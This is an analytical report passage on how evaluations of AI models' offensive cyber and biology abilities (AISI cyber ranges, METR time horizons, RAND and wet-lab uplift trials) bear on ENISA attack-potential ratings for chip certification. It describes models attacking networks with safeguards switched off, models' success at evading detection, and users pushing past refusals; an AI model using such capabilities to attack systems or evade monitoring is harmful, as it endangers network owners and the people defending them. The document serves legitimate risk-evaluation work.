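AISI's test is nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but it is low, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would have a more capable agent than the published figures suggest.

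Two reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people needed for the tasks, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

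Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the time a task takes a human is a good guide to how difficult it is for a model. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator converting horizons into attacker effort would have the same problem, because an hour of human time does not represent a fixed amount of difficulty.

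### What a 50% success rate says about an attack

A 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks could mean that a model has an even chance on each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The difference matters if an attacker can retry. With an even chance on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), but retrying a task the model can't do only adds to the attacker's costs.

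AISI's results on simulated networks include both patterns. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved a network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If that rate held and attempts were independent, five more attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success, and an attacker would need 3.3 attempts on average to solve the network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on a harder network that its successors solved every time.

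The attacker also has to be able to try again, but a failed attempt may destroy the chip, lock the card or alert the people defending the network. An attacker with only one chance needs much better odds than 50%, and models complete only shorter tasks that reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no figure for 99% reliability because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

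Even a perfect score would apply only to tasks like those in the test. Nearly all of those tasks have a solution by design, but a well-made chip may not have one that any attacker could find in a useful time. A 27-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that a model can defeat half of all products that would take an expert 27 hours to attack.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Real attacks consist of many dependent steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Like Cooling Tower, it has no defenders, and the attacker starts with access to part of it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The newer version later completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

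AISI then built Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and that AISI did not plant a way in. Security specialists from SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical time and cost:

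| Model | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The five hours in the headline come from the newer model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nobody helped the models, so the attack itself took essentially no person-hours.

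The test does not measure how much time AI saved. That would require knowing how long a skilled human team takes to break into the same network. Some news coverage instead compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it.

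Several conditions also made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching. A security team could make an attack take much longer, because an attacker avoiding attention may need to work slowly or stop for days. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and AISI describes the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

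Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives some idea of how results might differ on a monitored network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on Irregular's simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time on tasks that required evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, so the newer model was much better at breaking in but barely better at staying hidden. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because evaluators have no common standard for "hardened". Frontier Model Forum notes that developers do not agree on what counts as security best practice either.

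Tests run without safeguards are most relevant to attackers who can get a model that has none. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closest to this. In a separate analysis, AISI found that the best open-weight model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. The gap had previously been 6 to 10 months. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, attackers could have a freely available model with the abilities shown in the Zero Energy test during 2027.

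### From a published fix to a working attack

When a developer publishes a fix, it protects users who install it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw was. In the smartcard method's terms, the fix reveals part of what attackers would otherwise have to work out in the identification phase. Users who are slow to install it then depend on the remaining work taking attackers a long time.

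ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), the abstract of an October 2026 certification talk, says that attackers now use AI to make this comparison in minutes, but it gives no measurements. After locating a flaw, an attacker must still build a working attack. Tests on recent flaws suggest that this step is still hard for models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the gap may arise because the model's training data included public discussion of the older flaws. The scores do not show how long each success took.

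On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using AI models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

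By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). A working attack therefore existed within five days of the fix, though attackers may have had longer than that because of the leak. It is unclear why no mass attacks were reported. Websites may have updated quickly, the precautions may have worked, or attackers may have needed more time to use the flaws on a large scale. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that widespread harm doesn't always immediately follow the first working attack.

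Some developers' risk thresholds refer to this race. One of Meta's thresholds covers AI that finds critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and exploits them reliably "before defenders can find and patch them". How much time counts as dangerous under such a threshold depends on how fast the defenders are. If they use AI to find and fix flaws faster, the attacker has less time.

### Which stages of an attack become cheaper

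Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made an early attempt to connect tests of AI models with the resources an attack requires. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that AI's main danger in this area is that it could sharply reduce the resources needed for stages that have been expensive, slow or dependent on rare skill. For example, an expert can take months to find a previously unknown flaw. A defender cannot tell from a high score on a hacking exercise whether AI has reduced that time.

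Researchers have proposed tracking attack costs much as economists track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks whose cost they can measure again for each new model. To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They divide each kind into stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal. They then use incident records and expert interviews to help identify the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most.

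They test the model only after this, with tasks aimed at the bottlenecks. They list four ways to measure a fall in cost: how long a task takes with the model compared with a person or ordinary tools, the success rate, the skill a user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. They intend to combine the results into a single "cost differential score" for each model.

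DeepMind's approach resembles attack potential in that both measure security by the resources an attacker needs, including time and skill. But an attack potential score applies to one attack on one product, while DeepMind's applies to a model and covers many attacks. The bottlenecks are useful for rating time in either case, because making a two-day stage of a three-month attack instant saves only two days.

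The first results covered only part of the framework. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 unpublished challenges and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of tasks about avoiding detection and similar precautions, but on only about 6% of those that required exploiting a flaw. The researchers concluded that models of the time mostly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them new abilities. They based this conclusion on success rates and did not report how much time the model saved at each stage. They also acknowledge that estimates of a stage's cost are subjective.

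Those success rates are now badly out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been weakest at finding and exploiting flaws, but GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on Irregular's tests of those skills. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, which had been Gemini 2.0 Flash's best area. The two models took different tests, so comparing their percentages doesn't measure progress, but the bottleneck may have moved from getting in to staying unnoticed.

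The idea of looking for bottlenecks has lasted better. In its February 2026 report, Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers work out which steps hold attackers back and concentrate safeguards there. It describes a consensus around taking extra precautions at two thresholds: when a model substantially reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need, and when a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI considers that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", OpenAI's top risk level for cybersecurity. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

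AISI's figures for time and cost per solved network are close to what DeepMind wanted to measure, but without a human comparison they don't show how much time or money AI saves. Developers' thresholds are less exact. As the Forum lists them, the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give no number of hours or dollars. Several thresholds in developers' frameworks use words such as "significant" or "meaningful" to describe the help a model gives, and the Forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge how much help that is.

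## Attacker expertise and what uplift studies show

Both rating methods treat expertise as something a person has. A laboratory assesses how skilled an attacker must be for an attack to work, and until recently that skill came from training and experience. Now an attacker can also ask a model to explain a procedure, adapt it or carry it out. Uplift studies give the most direct evidence of how much this helps.

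### What the levels mean for someone with a model

In brief, a layman has no particular skill, a proficient attacker follows written procedures, an expert devises or adapts attacks, and "multiple experts" come from strictly different fields. Under ENISA's full definition, someone who can produce a new attack is an expert only if they also have deep knowledge of how such products protect themselves. However, skill with machines that a manual cannot teach is enough by itself to make someone an expert.

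Suppose someone with little training uses a model to turn a newly published research paper into a working attack. ENISA counts that task as expert work, but its definition of an expert also requires understanding, which this person lacks. On a strict reading, the attacker is still a layman. However, the laboratory rates the skill the attack requires, and the attack can hardly require an expert if someone who does not understand it can make it work.

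A practical question is whether a layman using a model should be rated as proficient. The model could explain each step of a procedure and fill in adjustments that the procedure leaves out, but the layman would still have to do the physical work and notice when the advice was wrong.

At the top level, the number of fields a model covers matters most. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, argues that language models can cover more subdisciplines than human experts can. A cryptographer with such a model might not need to recruit a hardware specialist, at least for advice. None of the trials described below tested this.

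ENISA's section on expertise does not mention AI models, so it does not directly answer these questions. It leaves ambiguous cases to the laboratory, but two of its instructions seem relevant. First, an attack may need an expert even when somebody has written out every step, if the steps are very complex to perform. That would limit how much a model's explanations can help an attacker. Second, the laboratory must rate how hard the attack would be for outsiders, who lack its in-house procedures. Outsiders can buy access to a capable model, so this instruction is no reason to leave models out of the rating.

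### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers give similar people the same task, let some of them use AI and compare the results. Assigning people to groups at random makes it unlikely that a large difference will arise just because one group was more able to begin with.

Four uplift studies from 2025 and 2026 cover biology and hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for producing a virus. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot of the same kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested only work that people can do on a computer.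 *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND.

| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished all three without AI, 5.2% with it |
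| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | A three-day laboratory procedure | 1 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt without AI, 3 of 5 with it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Biology questions and programming tasks | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | The easiest of three practice cyberattacks | AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users |

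Of these four results, only Zhang and colleagues' is too large to attribute to chance. All the models are now old.

The result of any such study depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 10% of novices can do a task with a textbook, 30% with a search engine, and 36% with a search engine and a model. The model appears to multiply success by 3.6 if the comparison group has only the textbook, but by only 1.2 if it has the search engine. If the comparison group lacks tools that real attackers have, researchers will credit the model with help that those tools would have given anyway. CSIS therefore recommends asking what a model adds to the tools an actor already has.

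Zhang and colleagues seem to have found this effect by accident. AI helped novices in seven of their eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the key research paper at the start. The group without AI scored 58%, and the group with AI scored 53%. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed the part where AI would have helped most. But they also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

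An internet-only group also becomes a weaker comparison over time. It fairly represented an attacker's alternatives when good models were scarce, but in 2026 an attacker can download a capable open-weight model for free. A study of what the newest model adds would therefore need to give its comparison group an older model.

Task difficulty also affects whether a study can detect uplift. If almost everyone succeeds without AI, there is little room for improvement, and if nobody succeeds with it, a real benefit may not show up. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no people in the comparison group can finish. Their task was too easy by this standard, since three of the five people without AI completed it within two attempts.

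### Novices in the laboratory and at the keyboard

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. Everyone could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, and the AI group could also use models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

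This null result does not show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

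The results suggest a modest benefit from AI. On a cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but dropping participants after random assignment makes a comparison less trustworthy.

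After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but the steps are not independent evidence, because everyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

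The Los Alamos pilot found a difference in the same direction but is far too small to add much evidence. The AI group led by three successes to one on the first attempt, and if AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four. Specialists also helped participants who were stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop pursuing statistical significance in such studies and record in detail where people succeed and fail. That is reasonable advice for a ten-person study, but a certifier who wants to know whether a skill has become common also needs numbers.

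In RAND's cyber trial, hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, novices gained more from AI than technical users did, and the gains came mostly at the beginning. AI seems to have given novices enough basic skill or motivation to keep going, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models together with some of their safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues tried to measure the models' help with less interference from safeguards.

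### Gains on paper

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure compares odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The success rate rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The two measures differ more when success is common, so odds 4.16 times as high would raise a 50% success rate to 81%, which is less than double.

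Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts who could search the internet. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. The comparison somewhat favors the novices because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the researchers describe the novices as having ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

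The novices often could not tell whether they were right. When they reported being 100% confident, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and those without it averaged about 35%, so AI improved their judgement but left it poor. An attacker this overconfident can waste weeks on a wrong answer unless the task gives quick feedback.

Both this study and the one by Hong and colleagues relied mainly on models from mid-2025, so better models do not explain why only one found a large gain. The results probably differ because the studies measured different outcomes. CSIS notes the same contrast. It cites research from the AI Security Institute in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. People who can write a protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

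Developers' own trials mostly stop at the written plan too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials of this kind showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

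Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, covers two more biology uplift trials. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the card, gives the main results. In one trial, people wrote a virology protocol, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Because Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, part of these differences may come from the participants rather than the models. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

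### When skilled people use AI

Most trials recruit novices because novices are easier to find. The public evidence on skilled attackers is thinner and harder to interpret.

The largest comparison comes from a hacking contest that Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held in November 2025 for 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best human team beat the best AI-assisted team. The speed advantage, however, was larger among elite teams. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* found that elite teams with AI were 4.1 times as fast as elite teams without it, compared with 1.4 times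 across all teams.

If those figures are right, AI mainly helped weaker teams solve more challenges and stronger teams finish sooner. But teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can set up a working agent may be better at hacking anyway. The organiser also sells training, so it may have a commercial interest in the results. RAND's randomised trial found the opposite pattern for speed. Among people who completed a challenge, AI made novices 2.2 times faster and technical users 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. RAND's participants also used models from up to several months earlier, and used them as chat partners. Together, the two results do not settle whether weaker or stronger attackers gain more speed.

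If AI lets a specialist finish a two-month attack in two weeks, a certification laboratory should lower the rating for elapsed time but not the one for expertise. Lowering both would count the same help twice, unless less skilled people could now carry out the attack too.

Skilled people may still gain the most from AI in absolute terms. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work. It also judges that the model stays below its threshold for help with new kinds of weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. One of the organisers of the wet-lab trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now because these will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult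 to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something.

### When AI does the expert's part

The evidence changed most when RAND gave the exercises to an agent instead of giving people chatbots. RAND concluded from this retest that novices can now solve all the exercises in under an hour. Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every one for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a program hung.

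RAND inferred what novices could do from how little the researchers contributed. It did not recruit a new group of novices, so the study is not an uplift trial. The inference is fairly strong, since a person who contributes almost nothing does not need much skill, though RAND acknowledges that some people would find installing the agent daunting.

The human trial and RAND's retest used the same exercises but differed in both the models and the way people used them, so they do not show how much of the gain came from either. They do show that an uplift result can become outdated within months, since the human trial ended in January 2026 and the retest used models that were available by April.

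RAND also compares these users with "script kiddies", attackers who run malicious code that more skilled programmers wrote. Such attackers resemble the smartcard method's second attacker, who receives a script from the first. An AI agent can now write such code on demand. If the same became possible for attacks on chips, the exploitation phase would no longer depend on an expert sharing the attack first.

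In 2025, the best model working alone scored higher than novices working with models on most of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while assisted novices scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the model tended to score better. Human trials are therefore a poor guide to AI's abilities in one respect, because they measure the user's habits along with the model.

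Criminal cases are consistent with these findings, though they have no comparison group. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts Anthropic's report of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the sophistication of an attack no longer indicates the sophistication of the attacker. This matters to anyone calibrating expertise ratings from past incidents.

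The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. The institute defines apprentice level as less than a year of experience, and expert level as tasks that typically require ten or more years. ENISA's levels depend on what someone can do, regardless of experience, so success at expert level in one system does not automatically count as expert level in the other.

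### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words. If tacit skill is the main obstacle to an attack, a model that only gives advice will not remove that obstacle. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that in biology, skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge.

The null result in the larger trial supports them, at least for the models of mid-2025. By then models were beating specialists on virology questions, yet access to the models did not noticeably raise the number of novices who finished the core work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if they needed to see how the work is done. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

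In an early version of the Los Alamos study, a model's instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. The model could handle video and speech. The researchers then switched to ChatGPT o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but some users complained that its answers were so detailed that they slowed the work down.

On the other side, Anthropic reports that Claude went from below to comfortably above expert level on a virology troubleshooting test within a year. The questions cover problems that arise at the bench, and the experts answered within their own specialities. The AI Security Institute also reports that models outperform PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their study can't establish that because no participant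 handled any equipment.

High test scores are also becoming less informative. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once scores are that high, further gains cannot show whether a newer model would help someone more with laboratory work.

The details of the wet-lab trial complicate both positions. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells without AI or a mentor, although this task was supposed to depend on hands-on technique that people normally learn from one. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. AI helped less on a task that depended on exact technical details, because models often got those details wrong and novices could not spot the errors. At least some of the failures therefore came from bad information rather than poor technique, and better models may correct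 that information.

It is also unclear whether the way people used the models limited their results. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might seem an obvious way to show a model what had gone wrong. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task. Hong and colleagues think novices may need more than the four hours of AI training they received. It is equally possible that the models could not have helped much more.

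The trial's results surprised most of the people who had predicted them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Forecasters expected 12% of novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both groups, which suggests they had misjudged the difficulty of the work as well as the effect of AI.

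None of these trials had participants work on chips. The biology results suggest that a model can help novices through some physical procedures, especially those that people can also learn from videos. They provide much less evidence about operating a machine for cutting into chips, which few people have filmed or used. So far, this evidence does not seem to undermine ENISA's rule that such machines can make even a simple, well-described attack expert work.

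### From measured uplift to an expertise level

The closest published parallel to changing an expertise level comes from AI safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model does not raise cyber risk unacceptably. The developer names a type of attacker, such as a technical non-expert, and a type of target. It then chooses test tasks that resemble the attack and checks whether the attacker with the model performs as well as the next type up, a cybersecurity apprentice. If not, the model has not moved the attacker to a higher tier.

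A certifier would ask nearly the same question in reverse, but the tiers differ. AISI's lowest tier is a person with some technical background, such as a data analyst, while a layman in ENISA's table may have none. The argument also depends on the test tasks being a good stand-in for the attack, which Goemans and colleagues treat as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A hacking exercise or a virology test would be a poor stand-in for an attack on a chip.

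Some developers' risk thresholds also name a skill level. According to Jackson and colleagues, Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's refers to a low- to medium-skilled actor. Neither threshold includes a way to establish that someone has moved up a level, and Jackson and colleagues complain that industry thresholds typically aren't grounded in specific threats.

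To support a change of level, a study would have to compare assisted people with unassisted people of the next level on the same task, and few do. Hong and colleagues had no experts for comparison. RAND's trial included people at two skill levels, each with and without AI, but too few at either level finished the harder attacks for a comparison to mean much. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with experts, and the novices scored higher on some tests, but the tests used only computer-based questions and the two groups had unequal time.

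Even a good comparison would give the certifier only the percentage of people who succeeded, and the definitions of the expertise levels do not specify what percentage is enough. In the wet-lab trial, five people with almost no experience finished the core tasks without AI. Someone could argue that the work is within a layman's reach, or that it is not, because 93% of laymen failed. Attackers also differ from the average participant. A criminal group can try many recruits and keep the best, and real attackers may be more persistent than people paid by the hour.

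An uplift study measures what a model adds, while a laboratory's attack potential score reflects the total difficulty for an attacker who uses everything available. If novices can learn a procedure from videos alone, AI may add nothing, even though the procedure no longer requires a skilled person. A certifier should therefore consider how well the AI-assisted group did, and not only the gap between it and the unassisted group.

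The novices in the wet-lab trial had to find a procedure themselves. Their task was harder than that of an attacker in the exploitation phase, who starts with full instructions, but they did not have to invent a procedure, as an attacker often must in the identification phase. Trials of novices with known procedures are therefore most useful to a certifier for judging the difference between layman and proficient. They provide little evidence about whether AI can replace the expert who finds the attack.

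The case for a lower expertise level is strongest for attacks on software with weaknesses like those in the exercises, because an agent has done the whole job there with almost no human skill. The case is weak for physical attacks on hardware, and untested for attacks that need several kinds of expert, where a model might replace one specialist but not another.

Trials cannot easily keep up with new models. According to METR, the wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model still predict what people can do with it. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants are there. METR says the main constraint is a shortage of people who can organise trials.

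## Equipment, access and inside knowledge

Suppose an attacker has recorded the power a chip draws during thousands of encryptions and needs a program to align the recordings and filter out noise. An expert might take three weeks to write it, while an AI agent might write it in an afternoon for someone who could not have written it alone. A laboratory could count the agent as equipment, expertise or saved time, and each choice changes a different factor in the rating.

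ENISA's smartcard document defines equipment as the hardware, software or "cloud/online services" needed to find or exploit a weakness. An AI model fits this definition whether the attacker uses it over the internet or downloads it. But the definition doesn't settle how to rate the model, because the same document lets laboratories rate some software by the effort of writing it.

### Software as equipment or as effort

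If an attacker develops complex software for the attack that they could not have bought, such as an advanced analysis tool, the laboratory may rate either the software as bespoke equipment or the time and expertise that went into writing it. If the laboratory already has such software and must adapt it to the product under test, it rates the adaptation separately in the identification phase.

However the laboratory rates the program, it cannot count the program again in the exploitation phase, because the second attacker receives the finished program along with the script. A program from an earlier evaluation counts as bespoke only while the laboratory considers it beyond the state of the art.

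A program used in an attack can be rated by the effort of writing it or as equipment. If an expert needs weeks to write it, both ratings reflect a real obstacle. If an agent writes it, the ratings can differ. Rated by effort, the program takes an afternoon and little skill. Rated as equipment, it could count as bespoke because nobody sells it, even though anyone with the same agent could have one made. ENISA adds that using bespoke equipment should lead to at least a Moderate rating, and a laboratory would probably not want an afternoon's work to have that effect. The laboratory could avoid this under the existing rules by rating the effort, or by using a lower equipment class, since simple attack scripts count as standard and more extensive programs as specialised.

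If the second attacker needs only the program the agent wrote, the agent is not used in the exploitation phase. But some attacks might need an agent every time, for example to interpret measurements as they arrive. The rule against counting software twice does not seem to cover that case, because it concerns software developed during identification.

When an attack needs several kinds of equipment, normally only the highest class counts. A model rated as standard equipment would therefore not change the equipment rating of a chip attack that already needs a specialised workbench, and AI would affect the score only through time and expertise. In a software attack that needs only the model and a computer, the model's class could determine the equipment rating.

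None of these rules mentions AI models as an attacker's tool. ENISA discusses machine learning only as a technique for analysing measurements, and the planned standard ISO/IEC 25959 concerns attacks on AI systems, according to ICCC's conference abstract. The nearest thing to guidance is a line in a slide presentation, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), which lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time needed to find and exploit a vulnerability and puts tooling under a separate heading. This is not a rule, but it suggests that GlobalPlatform's attack experts see agents mainly as a way to save time.

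ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers products such as payment terminals whose electronics sit inside a protective casing, generally measures time in hours of labour, with 8 hours to a day and 40 to a week. If part of an attack runs unattended, the laboratory divides that part's duration by three, because a computer can work around the clock. If agents are classified under time, the rule does not address whether to treat them as computers or as workers. An agent's unattended 120-hour run would count as one week if the laboratory treated the agent as a computer, but three weeks if it treated the agent as a worker.

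### Price bands and computing power

ENISA's price bands apply to each machine or workstation, new or refurbished, not to the attack as a whole. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. Personal computers, code analysis tools and high-end graphics cards count as standard. A high-end oscilloscope is specialised, and a workstation for reverse-engineering chips is bespoke.

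An attacker who uses a hosted AI model does not buy a machine. The sums mentioned earlier, under $20 for RAND's exercises and typically $168 for the Zero Energy network, are the costs of attacks, so the price bands do not directly apply to them. But standard equipment also includes anything an attacker can readily buy at a nearby shop or download from the internet, and a public AI service is about as easy to get.

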